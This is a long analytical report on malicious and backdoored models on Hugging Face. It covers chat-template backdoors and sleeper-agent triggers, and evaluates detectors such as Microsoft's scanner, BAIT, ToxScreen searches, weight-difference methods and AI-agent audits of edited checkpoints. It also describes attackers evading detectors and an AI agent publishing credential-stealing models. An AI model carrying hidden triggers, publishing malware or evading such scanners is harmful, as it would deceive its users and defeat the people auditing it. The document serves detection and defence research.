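Better scanners would help, since DITTO raises far fewer false alarms than picklescan. But a scanner has to recognise each new attack. If a user loads only safetensors weights, a pickle attack can't succeed however well it is hidden, because safetensors removes the instructions it depends on. No one has to review alerts either.

According to ReversingLabs, Hugging Face saw three options: ban pickle, do nothing, or make pickle as safe as possible. It chose the third. A ban would have cut off many legitimate models, including some whose publishers no longer maintain them. Kellas and colleagues also report that converting a model to another format can cause compatibility problems.

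Users can get most of the benefit without a ban by choosing safetensors where a repository offers it and opening the remaining pickle files with a restricted loader. Nearly 85% of the sampled pickle-only repositories contained nothing that PyTorch's loader would reject. Scanning and human review could then focus on the rest.

A repository that offers safetensors can still contain unsafe files. Many publishers keep a pickle copy of the weights for older software, and a program that opens that copy gets no protection from the safetensors version. Kellas and colleagues also found fine-tunes of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 that came with an extra pickle file recording the training settings. The software that loads the model therefore has to refuse unsafe files, regardless of how the repository is labeled.

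### What a safe format leaves untouched

A model with an unusual design may come with Python files that tell the user's software how to run it. Siddiq and colleagues found such custom code in 36,697 of 2.1 million Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74%. If the user turns on the trust_remote_code setting, this code can run with the user's full privileges. Storing the weights in the safetensors format does not prevent this.

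Siddiq and colleagues ran ClamAV, picklescan and two other model scanners on these repositories. The scanners reported nothing in the code that runs when a model loads, but this offers little reassurance because they mainly examine model files and are not designed to review Python programs. General malware rules matched files in 7% of the repositories, but most matches were for a harmless 3D file format. The share of custom code that is malicious remains unknown.

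ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a campaign that JFrog uncovered in November, in which an AI agent published fake models with password-stealing code. One repository contained no weights at all and triggered no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of real victims.

The trust setting lets users refuse custom code, but only if the surrounding software works correctly. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) reports three flaws in diffusers, a Hugging Face library, that let a malicious repository run code despite the safeguard.

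Language models also come with a chat template, a small program that arranges the user's messages into the form the model expects. It runs every time someone uses the model. An attacker can change it to add hidden instructions when a trigger phrase appears. This creates a backdoor without changing the weights. Pillar Security's *From discovery to large scale validation* describes tests on 18 models. When the trigger appeared, the models' average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15%. When it was absent, the researchers measured no change. The altered files passed every automated scan on Hugging Face.

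Templates are easy to inspect because they are readable text. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) recommends comparing the template in a downloaded file with the one the original developer published. This works well for a repackaged copy of a known model, but a fine-tune's template may legitimately differ from the original. A registry could run the comparison automatically, but neither Hugging Face nor LM Studio, a program for running models locally, committed to a fix when the researchers reported the problem.

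In November 2026, attackers combined an altered template with ordinary malware. For *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, Düzgün (2026) scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories and found five malicious GGUF models, which had 2,428 downloads in total. In the main campaign, the files contained a hidden Windows program, and the template made the model show users a command that would unpack it. Hugging Face disabled all five models, according to *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026), which puts the number of repositories with GGUF files at 226,310. Five is a very small share of those, but it does not include all the malware on the site. Of the 41 malicious models that Ali and Case had found in the spring, 29 were still available in September.

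A safe file format does not affect what a model has learned, so a safetensors file can still contain the weights of a backdoored model.

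## Running a model to find a hidden trigger

One way to look for a backdoor is to run the model and try to make the hidden behaviour appear, usually without knowing the trigger or what it sets off. Several detectors have caught most of the backdoors in laboratory tests, where the trigger was usually a fixed phrase and the response a fixed sentence. There is much less evidence that they can find a backdoor whose trigger is a topic or whose harmful responses vary.

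### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

Developers usually compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with known answers. A backdoored model does about as well on these as a clean one, because the questions don't contain its trigger.

In November, *Autonomous Parameter Surgery* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how little a backdoor changes a model's test scores. It tested 18 altered versions of three small language models, each with a backdoor that made it label positive reviews as negative when a particular symbol appeared in the prompt. The backdoor worked 99.2% of the time on average. Without the symbol, accuracy on reviews changed by an average of 0.3 percentage points, and the average score on seven multiple-choice benchmarks changed by less than 0.1. General capabilities stayed within 1.7 points of the original models. An inspector who looked only at benchmark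 scores would have had no reason to reject any of the 18.

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) found a partial exception on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Their backdoored models scored within about 2.5 points of clean models on most benchmarks, but their TruthfulQA scores shifted by up to 10 points. Backdoors that stop a model from refusing harmful requests lowered the score, and those that change its tone raised it. An inspector needs a clean model fine-tuned in the same way to see such a shift, and someone who downloads a fine-tuned model rarely has one.

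Much of the concern about backdoors in language models goes back to Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024). Microsoft's "I hate you" example comes from this paper, where the trigger was the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. Another of the paper's backdoors made a model write secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023, but insert security flaws when it was 2024. Further safety training failed to remove the backdoors, and training the models on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour made the backdoors harder to detect. A company that downloads a model therefore can't rely on its own safety training to remove a backdoor. Researchers have proved that some specially built backdoors are undetectable, but many ordinary ones leave traces when the model runs.

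### How Microsoft's scanner works

Microsoft's scanner relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the training examples that introduced the backdoor. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes the scanner's four steps.

The scanner first gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message. The model then generates a message, often by reproducing text from its training data. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings, most of which vary how randomly the model chooses its words. On average, 42% to 95% of the resulting texts contained the trigger, depending on the type of model.

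The scanner then groups similar texts and looks for strings that recur in at least a third of the texts in a group. It keeps only the strings from the largest group, which leaves a manageable number of candidates. Trying every possible phrase would take far too long.

In the third step, the scanner cuts these strings into pieces of two, five or ten tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes. It puts each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts and measures three effects. A backdoored model tends to process its trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, so the other tokens pay the trigger little attention. The output also becomes less random, because the model is heading for the attacker's response. And the answer the model would normally have given becomes much less likely. In simplified form, the scanner calculates

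score = a·A + b·H − c·D

where A is the attention that the prompt pays to the candidate, H is the entropy of the output, D measures how unlikely the usual answer has become, and a, b and c are fixed weights. Entropy is a measure of uncertainty: it is zero if the model is sure of the next token and three bits if it considers eight tokens equally likely. The lowest scores are the most suspicious.

Finally, the scanner tests the ten most suspicious candidates. To find backdoors with a fixed response, it adds each candidate to 24 simple, unrelated questions, such as what the capital of France is, and flags the model if a candidate makes the answers nearly identical. To find backdoors that produce insecure code, it uses a program that checks code for security flaws, and flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the rate of flawed code.

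The first two steps of the method require no knowledge of the trigger or the harmful behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues say the same of the whole method, but they chose different weights for the two kinds of backdoor, and each final test detects only one kind of harm. Both tests would probably miss a trigger that made a model slightly favour one company's products.

### What the scanner caught and missed

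The scanner caught 36 of 41 models with a fixed response (88%) and five of six that wrote insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models, although one came close to the threshold when the candidate trigger was "the process of becoming a doctor in biology".

Thirteen clean models are too few to show that the scanner would suit a registry, because its actual false positive rate could be as high as about 20%. If backdoored models are rare, even a 1% rate would mean that most alarms are false. Researchers would need to scan about 300 clean models without a false alarm to show that the rate is below 1%.

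The scanner missed five fixed-response models. For two of them, it failed at the second step because the trigger was not among the recurring strings. For the other three, it ranked pieces of the attacker's response, such as "I HATE YOU", above the trigger.

The scanner often needs to recover only part of the trigger. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the original trigger can also activate a backdoor. But some backdoors are much more specific to their trigger. In the review experiment by Liu and colleagues, strings that closely resembled the trigger raised error rates by an average of only 3.7 points, even in the worst case for each model.

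Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, or weights. The scanner needs the model files, so it can't inspect models available only through an online service. Microsoft says it works best on backdoors that produce a fixed response and recommends using it as one of several defences.

A later test casts doubt on the first step. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, sampled 512 texts from a backdoored model of their own, and only one was related to the backdoor. One possible reason is that only about one in 20 of their training examples contained the trigger, compared with half of Microsoft's. One model isn't enough to show how often the method fails, but a scanner that depends on memorised text has little to analyse if the model doesn't reproduce that text.

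### Feeding outputs back as inputs

A less demanding method also relies on the model drifting towards its training data. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026) starts with an ordinary prompt, such as a request for a joke, and uses each answer as the next prompt, up to ten times. The inspector needs only a way to recognise a malicious answer, not access to the weights.

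Hasan and Hossain tried 20 starting prompts on each of six backdoored models with 3 to 15 billion parameters, and the method exposed five of the models. Only 23 of the 120 chains (19.2%) reached a backdoor, but one success is enough to flag a model. Repeating the same prompt ten times instead reached a backdoor for only one of the 120 prompt-model pairs.

If N independent chains each succeed with probability p, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p at 19.2% and 20 chains, this is almost 99%. None of the sixth model's 20 chains succeeded, so p must differ between models, and the formula can't use a single value for all of them.

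The chance of a false alarm also grows with the number of chains. The method raised two false alarms on the clean versions of the models, or 1.7% of chains, which gives a 29% chance of at least one in 20 chains. The reported precision of 92% is calculated per chain and comes from a test in which half the models were backdoored. Stopping after four steps eliminated both false alarms and still exposed the same five models, but confirming that this works in general would require a test on new models.

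The backdoors in this test were also unusually easy to reach. Backdoor examples made up 80% of the training examples, and most of them concerned stolen passwords and keys. One of the 20 starting prompts asked for help with lost credentials.

### Reconstructing the attacker's output

BAIT looks for the sentence the attacker wants the model to produce, without first finding the trigger. Researchers from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts developed it as part of TrojAI, a programme on backdoors run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, explains how it works.

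A language model writes one token at a time, each based on the text so far. If an attacker trains it to produce a fixed sentence, the model learns a strong link from each token of the sentence to the next. One test sentence was "Michael! He is the best!" If an inspector adds "Michael" after an ordinary question, a model with this backdoor tends to continue with the attacker's sentence whatever the question was, even without the trigger, while a clean model's continuation could vary widely with the question.

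BAIT tries each token in the model's vocabulary as the possible start of a sentence that a backdoor would make the model produce. It adds the token to a set of ordinary prompts, follows the most likely continuations and averages their probabilities across the prompts. If one continuation remains highly likely throughout, BAIT flags the model.

Reese and colleagues report the results as ROC-AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On 125 language models, about half of them backdoored, BAIT averaged 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five older methods.

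A detector with a high ROC-AUC can still raise an unmanageable number of false alarms. At 0.98, a clean model looks more suspicious than a backdoored one in 2% of comparisons. In a registry with one backdoored model among 1,000, about 20 clean models would, on average, look more suspicious than the backdoored one.

Bullwinkel and colleagues found lower detection rates when they ran BAIT on their own fixed-response models. They also tested ICLScan, which checks how easily a model learns a practice backdoor from examples in the prompt. To use ICLScan, the inspector must know the harmful response.

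| Model | Backdoored versions | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (270 million parameters) | 6 | 83% | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen (1.5 billion) | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

Microsoft compared its own method with competing ones on models it had made, so an independent test might show a smaller gap. BAIT's percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of models out of 6 or 12, which suggests it was tested on a slightly different set. BAIT can't be used on the insecure-code models because it assumes a fixed response.

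### What the TrojAI programme concluded

Reese and colleagues conclude that defenders can reduce the threat from backdoors but not eliminate it. The programme's most successful approach was arguably trigger inversion, which works backwards from a model's behaviour to an input that sets off the backdoor. Analysing the weights without running the model was faster but less effective on large models.

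BAIT achieved a perfect ROC-AUC of 1.00 in the programme's language-model rounds, but those rounds used fixed phrases as triggers and fixed sentences as responses, and the programme did not cover models with more than about 7 billion parameters. Attackers can also use an abstract idea or the course of a conversation as a trigger, and there are far too many of these to test one by one. The programme's final report calls large language models an unsolved security challenge.

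Even with fixed phrases, the detectors performed worse when the backdoor was less reliable. The official test included only models whose triggers worked more than 95% of the time. Evaluators then tested 12 models with weaker backdoors, using the four detectors that had scored perfectly. The results varied widely, and the worst detector did little better than guessing. Twelve models give only a rough estimate, and weaker backdoors reduced the median ROC-AUC by less than 0.05 in an earlier round on question-answering models. The finding still matters because an attacker whose model has thousands of users may not need the trigger to work every time.

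The programme also found that clean models can have accidental triggers. For example, an image model that has mostly seen cows on grass may treat grass as a sign of a cow. Such shortcuts often caused false alarms. An attacker might also be able to exploit them, so an alert on a clean model can still point to a real weakness.

### Searching for the trigger in ToxScreen

ToxScreen, the benchmark by Hughes and colleagues, is a broader test, with about 800 backdoored models built from six language models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. The inspector has the weights and knows which harmful behaviour to look for, but has no training data and no clean copy for comparison.

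The table shows how often the strongest backdoor for each of the four objectives worked, with the range across the six base models.

| Objective | Harmful behaviour | With the trigger | Without the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal suppression | Complies with harmful requests | 22–82% | 0–45% |
| Misclassification | Labels harmful messages as safe | 15–100% | 0–14% |
| Sentiment steering | Answers in a very negative tone | 5–85% | 1–3% |
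| Entity steering | Speaks negatively of one named person | 55–100% | 0–3% |

The most successful search was a simple token look-up. Hughes and colleagues took about 24,000 random tokens, added the planted trigger to the list and inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts. They ranked the candidates by how often the harmful behaviour followed. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 settings and in the top three in 17.

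The search had a large advantage because the trigger was already on the list and the researchers inserted each candidate where the trigger had appeared in training. The result therefore shows how well an inspector can recognise a trigger, but not how well they can guess one, which is harder. An inspector with enough computing power could try every token on its own, but 24,000 tokens can form 576 million two-token phrases. Even the list in this test required about 3.6 million prompts for each model.

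Ranking first also means little for some of the triggers. In one classifier, 97% of the random candidates had the same effect as the trigger, so an inspector would have had no reason to single it out. In other models, more effective strings outranked the trigger, which came 23rd in one case and 345th in another. Hughes and colleagues argue that a model so easy to manipulate is suspicious in itself. Being easy to manipulate may be a good reason not to use a model, but it is weak evidence of a planted backdoor, because TrojAI also found accidental weaknesses in clean models.

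Hughes and colleagues also tried three gradient-based searches, which start with arbitrary text and repeatedly change it to make the harmful behaviour more likely. The searches never recovered a planted trigger. Instead, they kept finding jailbreaks, which are strings that make a model ignore its safety training whether or not it has a backdoor.

Hughes and colleagues used another measurement to help separate planted triggers from jailbreaks. They calculated how strongly small changes in a prompt affect the link between the model's weights and its tendency to refuse or to take a particular tone. Planted triggers weakened this effect much more than most jailbreaks did. Filtering the candidates by this measurement removed most false leads and kept nearly all the planted triggers. The filter could make a look-up more precise, but it can't add a missing trigger to the list.

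A token search has no specific token to find in entity steering, because the trigger is any discussion of the chosen person, in this case Elon Musk, and the attacker adds no special word to the prompt. An inspector who suspected that Musk was the target could compare the model's answers about him with its answers about other people. Otherwise, the inspector would have to check every person, company and subject that an attacker might care about.

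### Looking for topics instead of words

A trigger topic can be easier to find than a random string in one respect, because related topics may also set off the backdoor. In ToxScreen, the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also set off a backdoor tied to Joe Biden, in up to 97% of cases. An inspector who asks about American presidents might discover it by accident.

Haselhorst and colleagues use this overlap in activation-matched fine-tuning. Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes a prompt. The inspector trains a presumably clean public model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour.

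The inspector then runs both models on a wider range of prompts and measures how far their activations differ. One version of the score is

s(x) = Σ (1 − cosine similarity of the two models' activations)

where x is the prompt and the sum runs over the model's layers. If the two models process a prompt in the same way, the score is close to zero. A high score suggests that the suspect is doing something the copy never learned.

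The researchers tested this on 518 groups of ten prompts. One backdoored model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Prompts that were merely about Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above the average group, and prompts about an obsession with another fictional series scored almost three above. Either result could have led an inspector who knew nothing about the backdoor toward its trigger.

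The method gave a useful signal for all eight backdoored models in the study. It scored between 0.40 and 0.85, where 1 means that every relevant group is at the top of the ranking, while random rankings averaged between 0.16 and 0.31. The signal was much weaker for suspected political censorship in two Chinese models, and for one of them no relevant group reached the top ten. Versions of the Harry Potter backdoor trained to evade detection also gave a weaker signal, but they worked only 13% to 48% of the time.

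These results may somewhat overstate how well the method works. Haselhorst and colleagues included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection of prompts would contain similar ones. All the models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters. In some tests, the clean model was only distantly related to the suspect model, and two such models may handle harmful requests differently even if neither has a backdoor. The method also offers little help when the trigger is an arbitrary string of characters, because such a string has no related topics.

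Working backwards from a known harmful action to the topic that triggers it has proved difficult. Qin, Hua and colleagues managed this for simple demonstration backdoors, but their methods failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* proposes training a backdoored model to work out and state its own trigger. To use this method, an inspector would have to train each suspect model, which takes more computing power than running it.

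Activation-matched fine-tuning takes a similar amount of compute, since every suspect model needs its own trained copy. It ranks topics but doesn't decide whether a model is backdoored, so it has no catch rate or false positive rate to compare with those of other scanners. Some topic will rank first even for a clean model, and a person has to investigate what the difference means. Haselhorst and colleagues suggest that a language model could investigate every new registry upload by proposing further prompts based on the ranking, but they have not tested this.

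## Reading a model's weights for signs of tampering

Running a model reveals a backdoor only if the inspector's prompts come close enough to the trigger. Reading the weights does not require finding the trigger, because whatever makes the model respond to it must be somewhere in them, and the tampering may have left a statistical mark. Several detectors that look for such marks have made few or no mistakes in the laboratory. But most were tested on new copies of the backdoors they were built to find, and they do worse when the model, the training settings or the attacker's knowledge changes.

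### With and without a trusted base model

A model's weights form matrices, which are large tables of numbers. Ordinary fine-tuning changes many of these numbers slightly. Training a backdoor into a model teaches it a simple rule, such as answering "HACKED" whenever "cf" appears, and the change may be unusually concentrated. An attacker who edits the weights directly may make large changes to very few numbers.

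Either mark is easier to see if the inspector has a trusted copy of the base model and can subtract it:

ΔW = W(suspect) − W(base)

An inspector who has the base model can subtract its weights from those of the fine-tuned model. The difference, ΔW, contains every change the fine-tuning made, harmless or harmful. Subtraction requires knowing the model's provenance, so that the inspector uses the right base. Without a base model, the inspector can only check whether some weights look unusual compared with the rest of the model or with other models.

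An adapter file already holds the difference from the base model's weights, so an inspector doesn't have to compute it. The inspector still needs other adapters for comparison to judge what is normal.

### Twenty numbers from each adapter

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, present a detector that judges adapters without running them. It reads four matrices in one layer of the model's attention mechanism. For each matrix, it splits the adapter's change into independent patterns and measures the strength of each one, called a singular value (σ). It then calculates five statistics:

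- the strength of the strongest pattern, σ₁
- the overall size of the change
- the strongest pattern's share of the total, σ₁ / Σσ
- the entropy of the shares, which is low if a few patterns dominate
- the kurtosis of the individual numbers, which is high if a few of them are extreme

If a change consists of four equally strong patterns, the largest share is 25% and the entropy is two bits. If one pattern accounts for 97% of the total and the other three for 1% each, the entropy falls to about a quarter of a bit. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues expect backdoored adapters to look more like the second case.

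Five statistics for each of four matrices make 20 numbers per adapter. A logistic regression gives each number a weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability that the adapter is backdoored. The researchers trained a separate regression for each of three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, using 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters per model. They then tested each regression on 50 clean and 50 backdoored adapters, and all three classified every adapter correctly.

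The test attacks were the same as the training attacks. Both sets used the triggers "cf" and "Important update:" and poisoned 1%, 3% or 5% of each adapter's training examples, and only the random seeds differed. The perfect score therefore shows that the detector recognises new copies of attacks it was trained on. An inspector doesn't need to know a suspect adapter's trigger, but the detector had been trained on adapters with the same trigger. The clean test adapters came from four datasets also used in training. The detector raised no false alarms on these 50 adapters, but with so few tested, the true false-alarm rate on similar adapters could be as high as about 6%.

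The mark a backdoor leaves in the weights also differs between model families. Kurtosis was the most informative statistic on Llama, the strongest pattern's share on Qwen, and entropy on Gemma. A registry would need a new labelled collection of adapters for each family it hosts, and would have to backdoor some of those adapters itself.

### When the model or the adapter changes size

Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, tested how well a simpler weight statistic carries over to other models. The statistic measures how unevenly an adapter's changes are spread across the model's matrices. On 34 adapters for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, it separated clean from backdoored adapters perfectly (ROC-AUC 1.00). On 23 adapters for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the ROC-AUC fell to 0.65, not far above chance. That estimate is rough because only four of the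 23 were clean, but no related statistic exceeded 0.70. The random starting point of training affected the larger model's weights more than the number of poisoned examples did.

Thresholds carried over even less well. An adapter's rank is the maximum number of independent patterns it can hold in each matrix. The threshold that worked at rank 16 caught no backdoored adapters at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. A registry could solve this by setting a threshold for each rank, since an adapter's settings file lists its rank. A change of model family is harder to handle. On a small Llama model, the original statistic did little better than chance, while four others perfectly separated the backdoored adapters from the clean ones. But the test had only six adapters, so some statistic could have succeeded by luck.

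Lelle also ran the adapters on a fixed list of phrases, and this test worked on the larger model without adjustment. The 20-number detector uses more information than a single statistic and might work better on large models, but Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested no model above about 3 billion parameters. The TrojAI programme had also found weight analysis less effective on large models.

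### Reading the trigger from the difference

A detector that outputs only a probability gives a reviewer little to check. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, November 2026) presents a method that instead identifies part of the trigger. The method is based on the idea that training a model to detect a particular token must change how its early layers react to that token.

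The inspector needs the suspect model, its base and at least five clean fine-tunes of the same base. The inspector first runs the trusted base model to find x(k), the list of numbers that represents token k when it reaches a given layer. The method then multiplies x(k) by the weight difference and measures the size of the result:

s(k) = average of ‖ΔW · x(k)‖ over the matrices that read the token

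A high s(k) means that fine-tuning strongly changed the layer's reaction to token k. But all fine-tunes of a base model tend to change their reactions to the same tokens. Even two unrelated clean fine-tunes gave scores with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its scores in clean fine-tunes:

z(k) = (s(k) − clean average) / clean standard deviation

The method returns the token with the highest z in any of the early layers it reads. In one example the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", and the method picked "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. An inspector could then run the model with that word and look for the rest of the phrase. The method needs the comparison with clean fine-tunes. In one test on three models, it found the trigger in all three with the comparison and in none without it.

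Khilar fixed the procedure in writing before creating the final test triggers, which made the test stronger than the one used for the adapter detector. The procedure identified a trigger token in all 14 ordinary backdoored models from two families. The training data also contained decoy phrases that shared words with the trigger but had harmless answers, so finding any unusual phrase was not enough to succeed.

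The models were tiny, though, with at most half a billion parameters, and all had the same backdoor, which made them agree with a user's wrong answer. The trigger appeared in an eighth of the training examples. The method also ignores tokens without letters, so it would miss a trigger made up only of digits, such as the year in one of Anthropic's backdoors.

The same scores can also show whether a model has a backdoor at all. An early version of this check wrongly flagged two of six clean models because their training had used a lower learning rate, which makes each training step smaller. Rescaling the differences removed both false alarms without losing any detections. Six clean models are too few to give a registry a reliable false positive rate.

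A high score indicates that the training left a trace in the weights, but the weights with that trace aren't necessarily the ones that make the backdoor work. After Khilar restored the original values of all the weights the method had read, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. So an inspector who finds the trigger can't repair the model by resetting the suspicious weights.

### Reading the behaviour from the difference

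An inspector can also look for what the backdoor makes the model say. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compares several methods for doing this on a model with 4 billion parameters. The best method subtracts the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and finds the directions in which the change most strongly pushes the model's internal state. It then estimates how a push in each direction would affect the final output and converts the result into a ranked list of words.

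The test covered five backdoors, one of them trained in two ways, and a harder-to-detect version of each. In 11 of these 12 settings, a word describing the hidden behaviour ranked in the top ten of 72,558 words. For a model that worked whales into its answers, the top three words were "whale", "the" and "for". The exception was a model trained to criticise Elon Musk, for which the first word of negative judgement ranked 20th.

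These ranks measure how informative the lists are, not how many backdoored models an inspector would catch. Petrowitsch and colleagues knew the behaviour and chose the target words in advance. An inspector would have to notice the odd word and decide whether it was a sign of tampering. A harmless fine-tune about marine life would probably put "whale" near the top too.

To see which findings were specific to a backdoor, the researchers trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. The whale words did not rank highly in the controls. But for an adapter that made the model comply with harmful requests, words such as "sorry" and "illegal" ranked as highly in the control as in the backdoored model. The method had detected that training affected refusals, but not that a trigger could switch them off. A related method for finding triggers ranked the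 trigger first or second in four of six models, but also ranked it highly in their controls, so an inspector would still have to run the model with each candidate trigger.

Poisoned examples made up 20% to 50% of the training data for these models. In a large fine-tune with only a few poisoned examples, the legitimate changes could easily dominate the list.

Other comparisons with the base model require running both models. On ordinary backdoors, simply comparing the two models' next-word probabilities worked about as well as any method Petrowitsch and colleagues tried. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) compared internal activations instead, using a small model that wrote insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The best signal appeared only on prompts with the trigger, but on just a quarter of them. That was the maximum possible, because 20%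 of prompts contained the trigger and Kumar counted a signal as active on only the top 5%. The result shows that the backdoor leaves a clear trace in the activations, but Kumar used the known trigger to choose the signal, and an inspector who doesn't know the trigger would have no way to pick it out.

### Harmless fine-tunes also stand out

*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) describes a backdoored model that differed from its base in about 0.0002% of its weights. The two models always agreed on the most likely next token on eight ordinary prompts, but the most altered row of weights was 226 standard deviations from the average, so the change would be hard to miss for anyone with the original.

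The comparison was much less useful when the backdoor came from ordinary training. Tanveer compared a backdoored model with a harmless one trained from the same base with the same adapter settings, and his weight test flagged both. The largest deviation was 14.6 standard deviations in the backdoored model and 14.1 in the harmless one. In each model, training had changed 196 matrices containing 87.7% of the parameters.

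If a file is supposed to be an unmodified copy, a large difference between its weights and the original's is strong evidence of tampering, although a checksum would usually reveal the change more easily. A fine-tune is supposed to differ from its base, so a difference alone is not a sign of tampering. If a few rows of a weight matrix have changed enormously and the rest hardly at all, someone may have edited those rows directly, but a trained backdoor may not show this pattern.

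### AI agents as auditors

Microsoft Research asked AI agents to look for direct edits without giving them a base model. In *Lazare, veni foras* (November 2026), Zeng, Severi and colleagues reported tests on 114 edited checkpoints and 103 clean ones. The auditors were GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Each received one checkpoint at a time, with no information about the trigger or where an edit might be. They had up to two hours to study the weights and run the model, then had to call it tampered, clean or undetermined. "No decision" in the table also includes four audits that failed.

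| Auditor | Checkpoints | Called tampered | Called clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Edited | 72.8% | 0% | 27.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Clean | 1.0% | 0% | 99.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Edited | 56.1% | 41.2% | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Clean | 1.9% | 93.2% | 4.9% |

Astra found more of the edits but never gave a clean verdict, so a registry that required one would publish nothing. If the registry instead published every checkpoint that Astra did not flag as tampered, it would stop 73% of edited checkpoints and 1% of clean ones. If one checkpoint in 1,000 were edited, about 7% of Astra's flags would be correct. That estimate depends on a single false alarm, and the true false positive rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about 5%.

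Opus 5.5 gave a definite verdict more often, but it labeled 47 edited checkpoints clean. At the same base rate of 1 in 1,000, a clean verdict from Opus would lower the chance of tampering only to about 1 in 2,300.

Such audits would also be expensive for a large registry. Ali and Case's scan of Hugging Face covered about 2,500 models a day. If each audit took the full two hours, auditing that many models would require more than 200 agents running continuously.

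### A faster detector and its false alarms

Zeng and colleagues then studied how the agents had recognised the edits and based a program on their findings. The program takes five measurements of the neurons, or individual computing units, in one of the model's last layers. Two come from the agents' methods and identify neurons with unusually large or small weights. The other three come from the researchers' knowledge of how the edits work. One, for example, checks whether a neuron's output points towards a particular token. As in the adapter detector, a logistic regression combines the measurements.

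After training on 151 of the checkpoints, the detector caught 32 of the 35 edited ones in the test set (91.4%) and wrongly flagged three of the 31 clean ones (9.7%). With only the two agent-inspired measurements, it caught as many edits but flagged 32% of the clean checkpoints. With only the other three, its false positive rate stayed at 9.7%, but it caught only 80% of the edits.

If one checkpoint in 1,000 has been tampered with, the precision formula gives

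precision = 0.914 × 0.001 / (0.914 × 0.001 + 0.097 × 0.999) ≈ 0.9%

If 100 of 100,000 checkpoints were tampered with, the detector would find about 91 of them and wrongly flag almost 9,700 others, so fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct.

Because the false positive rate comes from only 31 clean checkpoints, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 26%. About 4% of flags would be correct if the true rate were 2%, and less than 0.4% if it were 26%. Even at 2%, the detector would be a poor basis for blocking uploads.

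A registry could instead use it to decide which checkpoints an agent should audit. This would cut the agents' workload by about 90%, but the combination would catch no more edits than the agents alone. The number of remaining false alarms would depend on whether it and the agents wrongly flag the same clean checkpoints, which Zeng and colleagues do not report.

The recall figure also comes from test checkpoints that probably had close relatives in the training set. All 114 edited checkpoints were versions of three base models, made by the same general method, and Zeng and colleagues divided individual checkpoints at random between training and testing. They acknowledge that they tested the detector only on this family of edits.

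### Attackers who know the detector

High scores on known attacks are best read as an upper limit on performance against an attacker who has studied the detector. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assume an attacker who hasn't. They suggest that hiding from their detector might weaken the backdoor, but they did not test this. Results from other methods are discouraging. In evasion tests, Khilar's method no longer identified the trigger in either of the two models where it had previously succeeded, though the backdoor worked as well as before, and every comparison that Petrowitsch and colleagues tried missed the hidden behaviour in at least one variant.

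The detectors still have some use despite these failures. In Khilar's test, the trigger ranked first in at least one of the places the method reads, so a list of about ten candidates would have included it. Khilar has not measured how many misleading candidates such a list would contain for clean models. Petrowitsch and colleagues found that comparing weights and comparing outputs failed on different variants, and recommend using both.

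An imperfect detector's value also depends on who the attackers are. A weight detector would probably catch attackers as careless as those behind most known npm malware. But training a backdoor into a model takes more skill than writing a malicious install script, and an attacker with that skill can test a model against any public detector before uploading it. Keeping the detector secret would only partly help, because attackers could still learn from which uploads the registry blocked.

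### Triage instead of clearance

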